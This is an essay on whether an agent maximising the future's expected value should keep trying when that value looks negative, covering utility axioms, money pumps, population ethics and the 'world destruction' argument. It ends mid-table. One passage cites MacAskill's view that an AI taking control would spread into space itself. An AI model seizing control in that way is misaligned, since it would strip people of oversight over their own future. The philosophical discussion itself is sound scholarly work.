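# Whether to Act Against a Maximising Objective When the Expected Value of Trying Looks Negative

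## The question and the theory of expected utility

An agent with a maximising objective aims for the best available result, rather than settling for a good one. The objective here is the value of the future as a whole. It is most important to longtermists, who believe that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most in many important decisions. The case for longtermism rests largely on scale. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that is even roughly possible, slightly raising the chance of such a future could outweigh anything an agent might do for people alive today.

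A future that large could also contain an enormous amount of suffering, and an attempt to improve it could make it worse. An agent may therefore estimate that trying to improve or preserve the future would do more harm than good, compared with leaving things as they are. Under the standard theory of rational choice, it should then stop trying, and in some cases work for the opposite. Whether the agent may disregard that result depends on what reason it had to follow the calculation in the first place.

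### Expected value and strict maximisation

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates it with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Nobody who takes the bet once walks away with £3, because the figure is a weighted average and not a prediction. In symbols, for an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

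EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × V(*o*)

Strict maximisation means always choosing the option with the highest expected value. Doing nothing is the status quo option, and it has an expected value like any other.

The rule differs from "do whatever will probably turn out best". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case of Frank Jackson's in which a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. If the partial cure is worth +90, the complete cure +100 and death −100, then drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0 (half of 100 plus half of −100). Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of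 the other two would be better. An agent deciding whether to intervene in the far future may likewise be right to give up an attempt that would have succeeded.

The rule can also favour long shots. In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian compare saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation, so a maximiser takes it and most likely saves nobody. They defend this choice by considering what the people in danger would want. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning and the certain rescue would reach one of them at random. Each has a 0.1% chance of survival if the rescuer plays safe and a 1% chance if the rescuer gambles, so all of them would ask for the gamble. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian concede that the argument does not apply if everyone knows beforehand whom the safe option would save, since that person would object.

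This defence works even for a single choice. The more familiar one, that maximising gives better results over many repeated choices, applies less well to a future that happens once, but Zhao revives it in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* by considering each choice as part of a larger series of decisions.

### The axioms and the money pump

Most decision theorists rest the case for maximising on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem imposes four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the conditions formally, and a plain version follows.

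Completeness requires the agent, for every pair of options, either to prefer one or to be indifferent between them. This is a strong demand. It is far from clear that anyone must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people live to sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires such a ranking.

Transitivity means that if an agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it also likes A at least as much as C.

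Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than getting B for certain, and another is worse. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small, for something better. Even people who call this unreasonable when C is their own death accept a small risk of dying when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

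Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever its options have in common. The online essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* gives the example of a bet on a fair coin in which a correct call of heads wins $10,000 and a correct call of tails wins $100. Anyone would call heads. If there is also a 3% chance that the organiser cancels the game, whichever call the player made, the player should still call heads, because the cancellation affects both calls equally. Yet independence is the condition people most famously break, in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

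The theorem states that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some assignment of numbers to outcomes, called a utility function, makes the agent's ranking of lotteries match the ranking by expected utility. The agent only has to choose as if it calculated expected utilities, and need not actually do so.

The best-known argument for accepting the conditions is the money pump, a series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra $500 does not make up for the lost prestige, but prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 does. This cycle violates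 transitivity. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 more to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A, ending up with the original contract and $60 less.

A candidate who foresaw the whole scheme would take the first swap, refuse the second, and keep C. But *Money-Pump Arguments* also contains a version that works even on a candidate with foresight. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave the candidate with A and end the meeting. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the candidate refuses again, he will offer C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. The second offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a small fee, and they prefer A even with the fee. So the candidate pays, although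 refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. The argument does not depend on money. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the fault lies in preferences that lead the agent to a plan it considers worse than another it could have followed.

The four conditions are not equally well supported. Gustafsson finds money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. In Bales's description of the continuity case, an agent that will accept no risk of some terrible outcome would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. That looks odd, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. This matters here because a person who refuses any chance of a hellish future, however much they must give up to avoid it, violates continuity, the condition with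 the weakest defence.

Some critics doubt that such arguments show much. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the related Dutch book arguments, which exhibit sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. That is correct, so any defence of the four conditions must rest on money pumps or on the conditions' own plausibility.

### Utility is not the same as value

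An agent can accept all four conditions without having to maximise expected value in the sense this question needs. The theorem guarantees that *some* utility function fits the agent's preferences, but not that utility rises in proportion to the amount of good in the world. Tarsney gives the example of an agent who cares only about saving lives and values every life equally. This agent can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions and still prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. The conditions require only that its utility never falls as more lives are saved.

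The gap can reverse the advice about whether to try. Suppose an attempt has a 30% chance of adding 100 units of value to the future, a 40% chance of removing 100, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is −10. An agent whose utility function puts the gain at 100 but the loss at only −50 gets an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = +10, and goes ahead without breaking any of the four conditions. It is hard to call this agent incoherent, but whether it is entitled to count a real loss of 100 as if it were 50 is an ethical question. Strict maximisation of value therefore needs a further premise, that the agent should be risk-neutral about the good of the world. Tarsney thinks the standard arguments for that premise are poor, and much of the dispute over negative expected values is in effect about whether to accept it.

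A second gap concerns the word "negative". Utilities in this theory have no natural zero. Adding the same number to every outcome's utility can turn negative utilities positive without changing any choice, so the sign means something only relative to a baseline. Two baselines are relevant here, and they are easy to confuse. The value of the future, with its good and bad added up, is measured against no future at all. The value of trying is measured against the results of the status quo option. If trying would leave the world at −10 on the first scale and doing nothing would leave it at −25, trying is still the better choice.

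### Dominance

Choosing a dominated option is bad on almost any theory, including theories that reject maximisation. There are two kinds of dominance. One option statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and a higher chance for some level. Tarsney explains the difference with two tickets on a fair coin. The table adds a third, the double ticket, which pays out whichever way the coin lands.

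| Ticket | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | $1 | $0 | 50% | 0% |
| Tails ticket | $0 | $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Double ticket | $1 | $2 | 100% | 50% |

The double ticket statewise dominates both of the others. The tails ticket does not statewise dominate the heads ticket, because the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. But the tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, because it gives as good a chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning at least $2.

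Anyone who accepts the statewise principle has a reason to accept the stochastic one. Because the coin is fair, it should make no difference if the tails ticket pays its $2 on heads instead. It would then pay more than the heads ticket on heads and the same on tails, so it would statewise dominate the heads ticket. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits stochastically dominated options, and he includes the main rivals of expected utility among the theories that forbid them. Dominance is therefore a useful minimum test for any rule proposed in place of maximisation.

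Dominance is a weak test. Suppose the attempt has a 30% chance of +100 and a 40% chance of −100, while the status quo is certain to yield 0. The status quo is then certain to reach at least 0, and the attempt has only a 60% chance of doing so. But the attempt has a 30% chance of reaching +100, and the status quo has none. Neither option dominates the other, so an agent guided by dominance alone may choose either. Tarsney argues that this freedom shrinks once the agent is sufficiently uncertain how much value the world contains apart from its own choice. If that uncertainty meets certain conditions, the option with the higher expected value dominates, which in this example would be doing nothing.

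### Why trying can look negative

People who report that "the expected value of trying is negative" may be describing quite different predicaments.

The simplest case is backfire. The agent may be confident that the future is worth having and still expect its own efforts to damage it. For example, the attempt with the 30% and 40% chances has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) + 0.3 × 0 = −10, measured as a change from the status quo. Doing nothing scores 0, so a strict maximiser abstains, much as Jill avoids drugs B and C. Abstaining follows from its objective, so a negative expected value alone creates no conflict with maximising. It rules out one option, and the agent can still look for a better one, such as a more careful version of the same plan.

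Deciding whether to protect the future is harder when the future looks bad. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future has a 55% chance of being worth +100 and a 45% chance of being worth −100, and that no future at all counts as 0. Survival then has an expected value of 55 − 45 = +10. If the two probabilities are swapped, the expected value is −10. A difference of ten percentage points in belief, on a question where nobody has good data, therefore determines whether an agent should protect the future. If *p* is the probability of the good future, the expected value of survival is 200*p* − 100, so each percentage point changes it by 2 and its sign changes at *p* = 0.5. The size of the outcomes matters just as much. If the probabilities stay at 55% and 45% but the bad future is worth −150, survival has an expected value of 55 − 67.5 = −12.5.

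If survival itself has negative expected value, the agent cannot avoid a negative score by doing nothing, as it can when the danger is that trying will backfire. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 80% if the agent does nothing and 81% if it tries, and that survival is worth −10 and extinction 0. Doing nothing then scores −8 and trying scores −8.1. The agent should not try, but anything that made survival less likely would score higher than doing nothing, so maximisation begins to recommend actions that almost nobody would accept.

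In the remaining case, the evidence does not settle whether the expected value of survival is positive or negative. Suppose the agent cannot justify picking any one probability of a good future between 45% and 55%. The expected value of survival then ranges from −10 to +10, and there is no single number to maximise. Philosophers call an agent clueless when it has no justified view about which option has the better total consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty traces the problem to the long-term, indirect effects that even everyday choices have. Cluelessness differs from an estimate of exactly zero. If the agent valued survival at exactly 0, any small extra benefit, such as a bonus of 1, should decide the choice. Adding the same bonus to a range from −10 to +10 gives a range from −9 to +11, which still includes both negative and positive values, so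 the choice remains unsettled. Because the agent cannot rank the options, completeness is the one of the four conditions that is in doubt.

### What acting against the objective can mean

The phrase "acting against a maximising objective" is just as ambiguous. It can mean refusing what the objective recommends, as when an agent works out that the highest-scoring option is to make a bad future less likely, but does nothing. It can mean continuing to try even though the agent calculates that trying is worse than doing nothing. Or it can mean adopting another rule, under which the highest expected value is no longer decisive.

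Refusing and continuing are actions, and neither supplies its own justification. An agent that continues at −10 while fully endorsing the calculation is failing by its own standard. It may reply that it cares about more than the future's value. It might think, for instance, that giving up on humanity is a kind of betrayal, whatever the consequences. Expected utility theory can accommodate this, because a description of an outcome may include the act that led to it, and the agent can then assign a low utility to any outcome it reached by betrayal. But such an agent has changed its objective, so it is no longer an example of an agent defying the old one. Gustafsson stresses a further problem in his discussion of money pumps, which is that the axioms rule out no pattern of choice if an agent may redescribe outcomes as finely as it likes.

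Adopting a rule other than maximising expected utility is a more serious proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four difficulties that have led theorists to develop rivals to expected utility: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are difficult to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. An agent unsure whether the future's value is positive or negative can face all four. A different rule can also permit conduct that looked like a lapse. Tarsney's proposal forbids only stochastically dominated options, so an agent that follows it may make the attempt worth −10 or not, at least when uncertainty about the rest of the world does not make one option dominate the other. A less radical approach is to keep maximisation as the criterion of rightness but use another procedure for everyday decisions.

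An agent cannot choose a decision rule because of the answer it gives. Someone who maximises expected value when it is positive but becomes cautious when it is negative has given no reason for the switch. A reason would also have to hold when the expected value is positive, where the same cautious rule may require passing up an attempt that maximisation recommends.

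## How the sign of the future's value is estimated

The earlier example of survival had a 55% chance of a good future and a 45% chance of a bad one. Those two numbers stood in for a longer calculation:

Value of survival = H − *w* × S − A

H is the expected happiness in a future with humanity and S is the expected suffering, each summed over all scenarios and weighted by their probabilities. The weight *w* is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. A is the value of whatever would exist if humanity did not. The sign of the future's value depends only on H − *w*S, because that value is measured against no future at all. An agent deciding whether to protect humanity also needs to consider A.

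In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider most of these terms and conclude in favour of survival, though their critics dispute nearly every term. The paper assumes that welfare adds up across individuals and that an extra life with positive welfare makes the world better. It also assumes that most of the value or disvalue lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, since those futures contain most of the expected beings.

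### The chances of very good and very bad futures

Much of the optimism about the future's value starts from history. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious disease, and moral concern has widened from the tribe towards humanity as a whole. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not passed peer review, presents this case and then argues that nobody can project these trends far enough. In Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic experts, the accuracy of forecasts fell towards chance at about five years ahead. Some demographers distrust population forecasts beyond 30 years. Yet the estimates that make the future look astronomically valuable assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

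The trends are also less clear than they look. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, notes that happiness in the US General Social Survey has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the pandemic. Most of the progress has also benefited a narrow range of beings, and most beings in the far future may fall outside that range.

The preprint concludes that if we are completely ignorant, we should give good and bad futures equal probability, which brings the expected value of the future down to zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives of the people it saved. This step is weaker than the evidence about forecasting, because equal probabilities give zero only if the good futures are as good as the bad ones are bad, and if we are completely ignorant, we don't know that either. An agent that ignorant may do better to keep a range of estimates than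 to settle on zero.

The argument from intentions does not depend on any trend continuing. Future people will probably have powerful tools for getting what they want, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what those people would want with what we would want after careful reflection. Future preferences are parallel to ours if they favour what we would value, anti-parallel if they favour exactly what we would deplore, and orthogonal if they concern things we find neutral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect plenty of parallel and orthogonal preferences but few anti-parallel ones, because there are far more ways to differ from a set of values than to invert it.

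The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*. According to the forum post *trish's shortform*, which summarises his version from a podcast, he argues that some altruists will systematically pursue what is good, while very few sadists will systematically pursue what is bad. MacAskill accepts that the worst possible future is worse than the best one is good, but he thinks the best is much more likely. For example, if the best future were worth +100 and the worst −200, the best would have to be more than twice as likely for their combined expected value to be positive.

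An obvious objection is that the worst things people do now are mostly by-products. Factory farming exists because people want cheap meat, and it doesn't require anyone to want the animals to suffer. Anthis thinks this evidence suggests both that people rarely aim at harm and that their aims matter less than optimists suppose. One could even call the harm intentional, since people could end factory farming and choose not to. He adds that an agent with no desire to be cruel might still threaten to create suffering to extract resources from a rival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves grant that side effects could outweigh intended benefits, especially if the agents in charge are indifferent to beings that matter morally.

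Two further objections weaken the argument from intentions. Human kindness and cooperation depend on evolved brains, and people who can redesign their own minds may not keep those traits. Value may also be harder to produce than disvalue. If a good world needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and pleasure all at once, most worlds will lack something important, whereas intense pain is bad on its own. I still think the argument is good evidence that deliberately created hells are unlikely.

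 It gives much less reason to think that the by-products will be small.

Anthis scored each argument on both sides and combined the scores in several ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative about 40% and weakly positive about 30%. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often different methods gave each answer, so they are not probabilities that the future will be bad. He advises readers to be very sceptical of all such estimates.

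### The weight of suffering

Two estimators who make the same predictions about the future can disagree about whether its value is positive or negative, because they give suffering different weights. Suppose both expect four units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If suffering counts as much as happiness, the net value per unit of suffering is 4 − 1 = +3. If suffering counts three times as much, the net value is 4 − 3 = +1. At a weight of four it is zero, and at any higher weight it is negative.

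The weight *w* means little until someone has fixed the units. Anthis sees no natural unit of welfare, so he defines one unit of suffering as being as bad as one unit of happiness is good. *w* is then always 1, and any special badness of agony appears as a larger S. An estimator who counts torture as many units and then multiplies it by a high weight has counted its special badness twice.

Uncertainty about the weight can also determine the sign. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that the right weight is 1 and 20% confident that it is 20. The bundle is worth +3 on the first view and 4 − 20 = −16 on the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−16) = −0.8. The total is negative because of a view the agent thinks is probably false. This calculation assumes that a unit means the same thing under both moral views, which many philosophers doubt.

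Some views go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. The main argument for them compares two worlds. The first contains a billion people with perfect lives, each worth +100, for a total of 100 billion. The second contains two billion people in torment, each at −100, and four trillion whose lives are barely good, each at +0.1. Its total is 400 billion − 200 billion = 200 billion, so simple addition ranks it above the first. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering ten times the weight does not avoid it, because adding enough barely good lives restores the ranking. To avoid it, a view must hold that no number of barely good lives can outweigh the torment.

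Defenders of addition reply that nobody can picture four trillion lives, so our intuitions about them deserve little trust. The opposite intuition, that life is worth its pains, is also suspect, because evolution would favour creatures that held it whether or not it was true. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that few contemporary philosophers take seriously negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts and that an outcome with more of it is always worse. The standard objection is that this view would count everyone's painless death as an improvement. Mogensen points out that, strictly, this follows only for the end of all beings that can suffer, since human extinction would leave other animals behind.

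Brauner and Grosse-Holz think space settlement has negative expected value only on views that give suffering fairly strong priority. They say that a majority of welfare-focused views favour it, but not an overwhelming majority.

### Whether creating happy lives is a good

Many people believe that it is bad to create a miserable life but neither good nor bad to create a happy one, a view philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. It seems to remove most of H from the formula and leave S in place. Any large future will include some miserable people, so extinction would appear better however happy everyone else was.

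Mogensen argues that this conclusion does not follow. It depends on the assumption that adding something neutral to something bad always gives something bad, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject. He compares three outcomes, in which the numbers are each person's lifetime welfare.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | never exists | never exists |
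| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Modest only adds two lives worth living to Small, so by the asymmetry Small is not better than Modest. Mixed is better than Modest, because the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If Small were better than Mixed, it would also be better than Modest, which contradicts the first step. So Small is not better than Mixed, even though Mixed includes a life not worth living. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because neutral additions can swallow up bad things.

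Neutral additions can also cancel out gains. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6, which is a gain, and Beom-seok comes into existence with a welfare of 1, which is a neutral addition. An outcome in which both have 5 is better than this one, since it is equal and has a higher total. But by the asymmetry, that outcome is no better than Afryea living alone at 5, so the first outcome is no better either. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore be unable to call survival better or worse than extinction, even if almost every future life is excellent.

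Mogensen uses similar reasoning against David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm because every life contains some pain and nobody misses the pleasures of a life never begun. Benatar allows that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. A life with great happiness and one brief pain seems better than that mild life. If so, the happier life is also no worse than never existing, and its brief pain does not make it a harm overall.

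Critical-level views are a compromise on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold is 2, a thousand lives at +1 each contribute −1,000 in total, even though all of those people are glad to be alive. The sign of a crowded future's value therefore depends on how good typical lives are, and someone who expects total happiness to be high may still estimate that the value is negative.

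### Animals and digital minds

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that there are three to four times as many farmed land animals as humans, and about 13 times as many farmed fish. Wild vertebrates outnumber humans by about 10,000 to one, and insects and spiders outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of a civilisation like ours spreading through space gives a positive value if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. If a typical vertebrate had a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons, 10,000 such animals would count as much as one person under the first rule and as much as 100 people under the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think many small wild animals live briefly and die painfully, so giving them more weight turns the total negative. No experiment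 has shown which rule is right, and they warn that changing other low-confidence assumptions could flip the sign again.

Humanity also reduces the number of wild animals. Mogensen cites an average fall of 28% in land vertebrate populations over forty years. This decline counts against humanity if those animals have good lives, and in its favour if they mostly suffer. Awkwardly, on the critical-level view, eliminating wild animals could improve the world even if most of them have lives worth living, because those lives might still fall below the threshold.

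Mogensen describes one way to resist the argument that farmed animals make humanity's existence undesirable. If some goods, such as autonomy, artistic creativity and scientific understanding, belong to a higher dimension of welfare that always takes priority over simple pleasures and pains, then some human lives could be so good that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. Whether this helps with chickens raised for meat depends on how bad their lives are. One expert he cites describes the conditions as Dante-esque, while others deny that such farms cause large-scale suffering. The argument also works only if suffering has no higher dimension of its own, which people who have thought about torture may find hard to believe.

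Extrapolating from animals may be of little use if most future minds run on computers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider minds that powerful agents create as tools for work, experiments or entertainment, which could far outnumber their makers. Nobody knows whether such minds would be happy or miserable by default, since every feeling creature we know of is a product of evolution. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that even slight concern for them would help a great deal, and that future agents would devote far more resources to creating blissful minds than tormented ones. Anthis is less hopeful, because beings that can suffer may lack the power to protect themselves or leave, and cooperation tends to benefit those with something to offer. Factory farming, the main precedent, suggests that powerful agents may cause immense suffering for a small convenience.

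### What would exist without humanity

If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or an extraterrestrial civilisation might settle the space that humans would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that such successors would probably share fewer of our considered values than our descendants would. This matters most to pessimists, because someone who thinks a human future is bad should usually expect the replacement to be worse, and so has some reason to prefer human survival.

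The size of this effect depends on how likely a replacement is. Let a human future be worth −10, let *p* be the probability that others take humanity's place, and let their future be *x* times as bad. Without humanity the expected value is −10*px*, so survival is better only if *px* is greater than 1. For survival to be better, the replacement's future must be more than twice as bad as the human one if the chance of a replacement is 50%, and more than ten times as bad if the chance is 10%.

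Critics doubt that the condition holds. A new species on Earth might need millions of years to develop, and by then the expansion of the universe would have left less of space within its reach. Strange values might produce less suffering as well as less happiness. On the other hand, wild animals would continue to suffer on Earth after humans were gone, and a humane civilisation might one day relieve that suffering. There is so little evidence about other civilisations that any estimate of *x* is close to a guess.

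MacAskill thinks a replacement is very likely. Commenting on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he gave a chance of under 1% that some event before 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He thinks that if a catastrophe killed everyone, another technologically capable species would probably evolve, and that if artificial intelligence took control, it would spread into space itself. On this view, preventing extinction mostly changes who shapes the future, so A may matter as much as H and S.

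Brauner and Grosse-Holz weigh these considerations and conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk range from neutral to extremely positive on most views that evaluate actions by their consequences. They conclude this partly because such efforts also often prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage international cooperation. They give little weight to the argument that survival keeps options open for wiser descendants. An agent could accept their conclusion and still think that the future itself is bad.

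### When the expected value may not exist

The calculation so far is uncertain, and it also depends on the future having an expected value. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may not have one.

The Cauchy distribution shows how this can happen. Its density at each value *v* is 1/(π(1 + *v*²)), which peaks at zero and falls evenly on both sides. Despite this symmetry, its expected value is undefined rather than zero, because very large values remain too likely. Positive outcomes up to 10 contribute a total of about 0.73, those up to 1,000 about 2.2, and those up to a million about 4.4. This total grows without limit, and the negative outcomes do the same in the other direction, so the full calculation subtracts infinity from infinity.

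If we cut off the extremes, the sign of the result depends entirely on an arbitrary decision about where to stop. Ignoring everything beyond a million in both directions gives zero. Counting gains up to two million but losses only up to one million gives about +0.22, and the reverse gives about −0.22. Moving both limits further out by the same factor makes almost no difference to these figures.

More data would not help either. The average of many dice rolls settles down as the rolls accumulate, but the average of draws from a standard Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, however many draws go into it. A single draw has a 50% chance of landing more than 1 away from zero, and so does the average of a million draws, because occasional enormous values dominate the average.

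In Wilkinson's model, the far future behaves similarly. Civilisation spreads into separate clusters, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The value of the future is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan, and the average year is equally likely to be good or bad. Very long histories are then likely enough to make both the positive and the negative contributions infinite.

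The even split between good and bad is unrealistic, as Wilkinson says, but changing it to 90% good and 10% bad would not solve the problem, because 90% of infinity minus 10% of infinity is still undefined. An agent who thinks the model is probably wrong still has this problem, because giving the model any probability above zero makes the whole estimate undefined. Expected value then cannot rank any two options, including trying and the status quo.

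The most natural objection is that growth cannot continue for ever, because physical resources will run out. Wilkinson replies that this may well be true, but we probably do not know it, so we cannot give endless growth a probability of exactly zero. His conclusion therefore depends on a possibility that many people would regard as negligible. But longtermists often appeal to small chances of enormous futures, so they would need a reason to ignore this one.

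Wilkinson argues that several existing extensions of expected value theory fail on his model, but he defends a stronger one that can rank the options while staying neutral about risk. He also discusses, but does not endorse, making the options comparable by becoming sensitive to risk.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Recent discussion among longtermists has shifted from whether humanity survives towards how good its future would be. In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held an Existential Choices Debate Week. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited users to mark on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth.

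Commenters in the *Discussion Thread* had widely different views on the sign. One voter thought the future's value was positive but "not robustly so", another thought it was negative on the current trajectory, and a third wrote "I genuinely have no idea". But the vote did not measure opinion about the sign. Some people favoured preventing extinction because they saw no practical way to improve the future, and at least one ignored the definition of "our". Someone confident that the future will be good could also disagree with the statement.

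MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, argues for improving futures in which humanity survives. According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, raising the value of such futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would be as good as eliminating the risk that humanity does not survive. This holds if the chance of survival is 80%. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10% = 8% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk raises it to 10%, and so does improving the futures in which humanity survives, since 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

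These percentages measure how far the future falls short of the best possible one, not whether its value is positive or negative. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that MacAskill estimated in *What We Owe the Future* that a surviving humanity would, on average, achieve under 1% of the value open to it. He has since revised his view, but even 1% of an enormous positive value is still enormous. Someone can believe that nearly all the potential value will be lost and still have a strong reason to prevent extinction.

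Hutchinson's explanations for the shift away from extinction also have little to do with the possibility that the future's value is negative. She mentions better prospects for making AI systems do what people intend, steady but fairly fast progress in AI, and worse government in the United States than she might have expected. She suspects that social influences also played a part, such as the appeal of causes that people outside longtermism support too. She is unsure how far to change her own priorities.

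MacAskill offered some evidence of the shift from a survey he ran at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked respondents, "How would you rank each of these cause areas, in terms of priority?", and told them to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second, and biological risks fifth out of nine. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably not typical. The survey had no question about whether they expected the future to be good or bad.

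## What strict maximisation recommends when the sign is negative

If survival is worth −10 and extinction 0, anything that makes survival less likely raises the expected value of the future. Philosophers noticed this kind of result decades before the term "longtermism" existed, and first used it to object to a theory that counts only suffering.

### The ruler with the weapon

Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for the least avoidable suffering for everyone rather than the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying a natural death, so using the weapon is certain to reduce suffering. A ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would therefore have a duty to use it. Smart thought this would plainly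 be wicked.

Popper also had principles in favour of tolerance and against tyranny, and a ruler who kills everybody presumably violates at least one of them. Smart answered that we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer if the world were destroyed. He thought ordinary utilitarianism did better, because it also counts the happiness the victims would have enjoyed.

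That defence is only as good as its forecast. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who also used the objection, wrote in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could become a "benevolent world exploder" only by sharing Schopenhauer's belief that sentient beings are inevitably, or for the most part, more miserable than happy. Smart himself was more cheerful. In *Ethics, Persuasion, and Truth* (1984), he recalled what surgery and childbirth were like a century earlier, and hoped that our descendants in a million years might be happy beyond anything we can imagine.

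Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that classical utilitarianism can favour ending the world even on assumptions much less pessimistic than Schopenhauer's. Everyone alive today could be happy, with the rest of their lives worth +5 in total, but if all later lives are worth −15, the future is worth −10 and the theory ranks a painless end above it.

### The argument in steps

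Against classical utilitarianism, which Knutsson calls traditional utilitarianism, the argument runs as follows.

1. An act is right if and only if no other available act has a higher expected value.
2. The value of an outcome is its total happiness minus its total suffering, and nothing else counts.
3. If sentient life continues, the future has a negative expected value, whatever the agent does to improve it.
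4. The agent can end all sentient life painlessly, which would leave a value of zero.
5. So it would be right for the agent to end all sentient life.
6. It would not be right.
7. So at least one of the first four premises is false.

Premises 3 and 4 describe a situation, so a critic of utilitarianism can stipulate them, as R. N. Smart stipulated the weapon. Anyone who agrees with premise 6 about the imagined case must then give up premise 1 or premise 2. In a real decision, premise 3 is the doubtful one. A negative estimate of the future does not establish it, because the agent might be able to improve the future.

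Classical utilitarianism can also recommend killing everyone when the future's expected value is positive. If the future is worth +100, and somebody could kill everyone and replace them with beings whose future would be worth +101, the theory implies that doing so is right. Knutsson sets out five such cases. Dale Jamieson reported in 1984 that a version of this replacement argument had led many philosophers to reject the theory, but academics have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the corresponding objection to negative utilitarianism.

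| Case | The world as it stands | Result of killing everyone | Theory under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Contains suffering | No more suffering | Negative utilitarianism |
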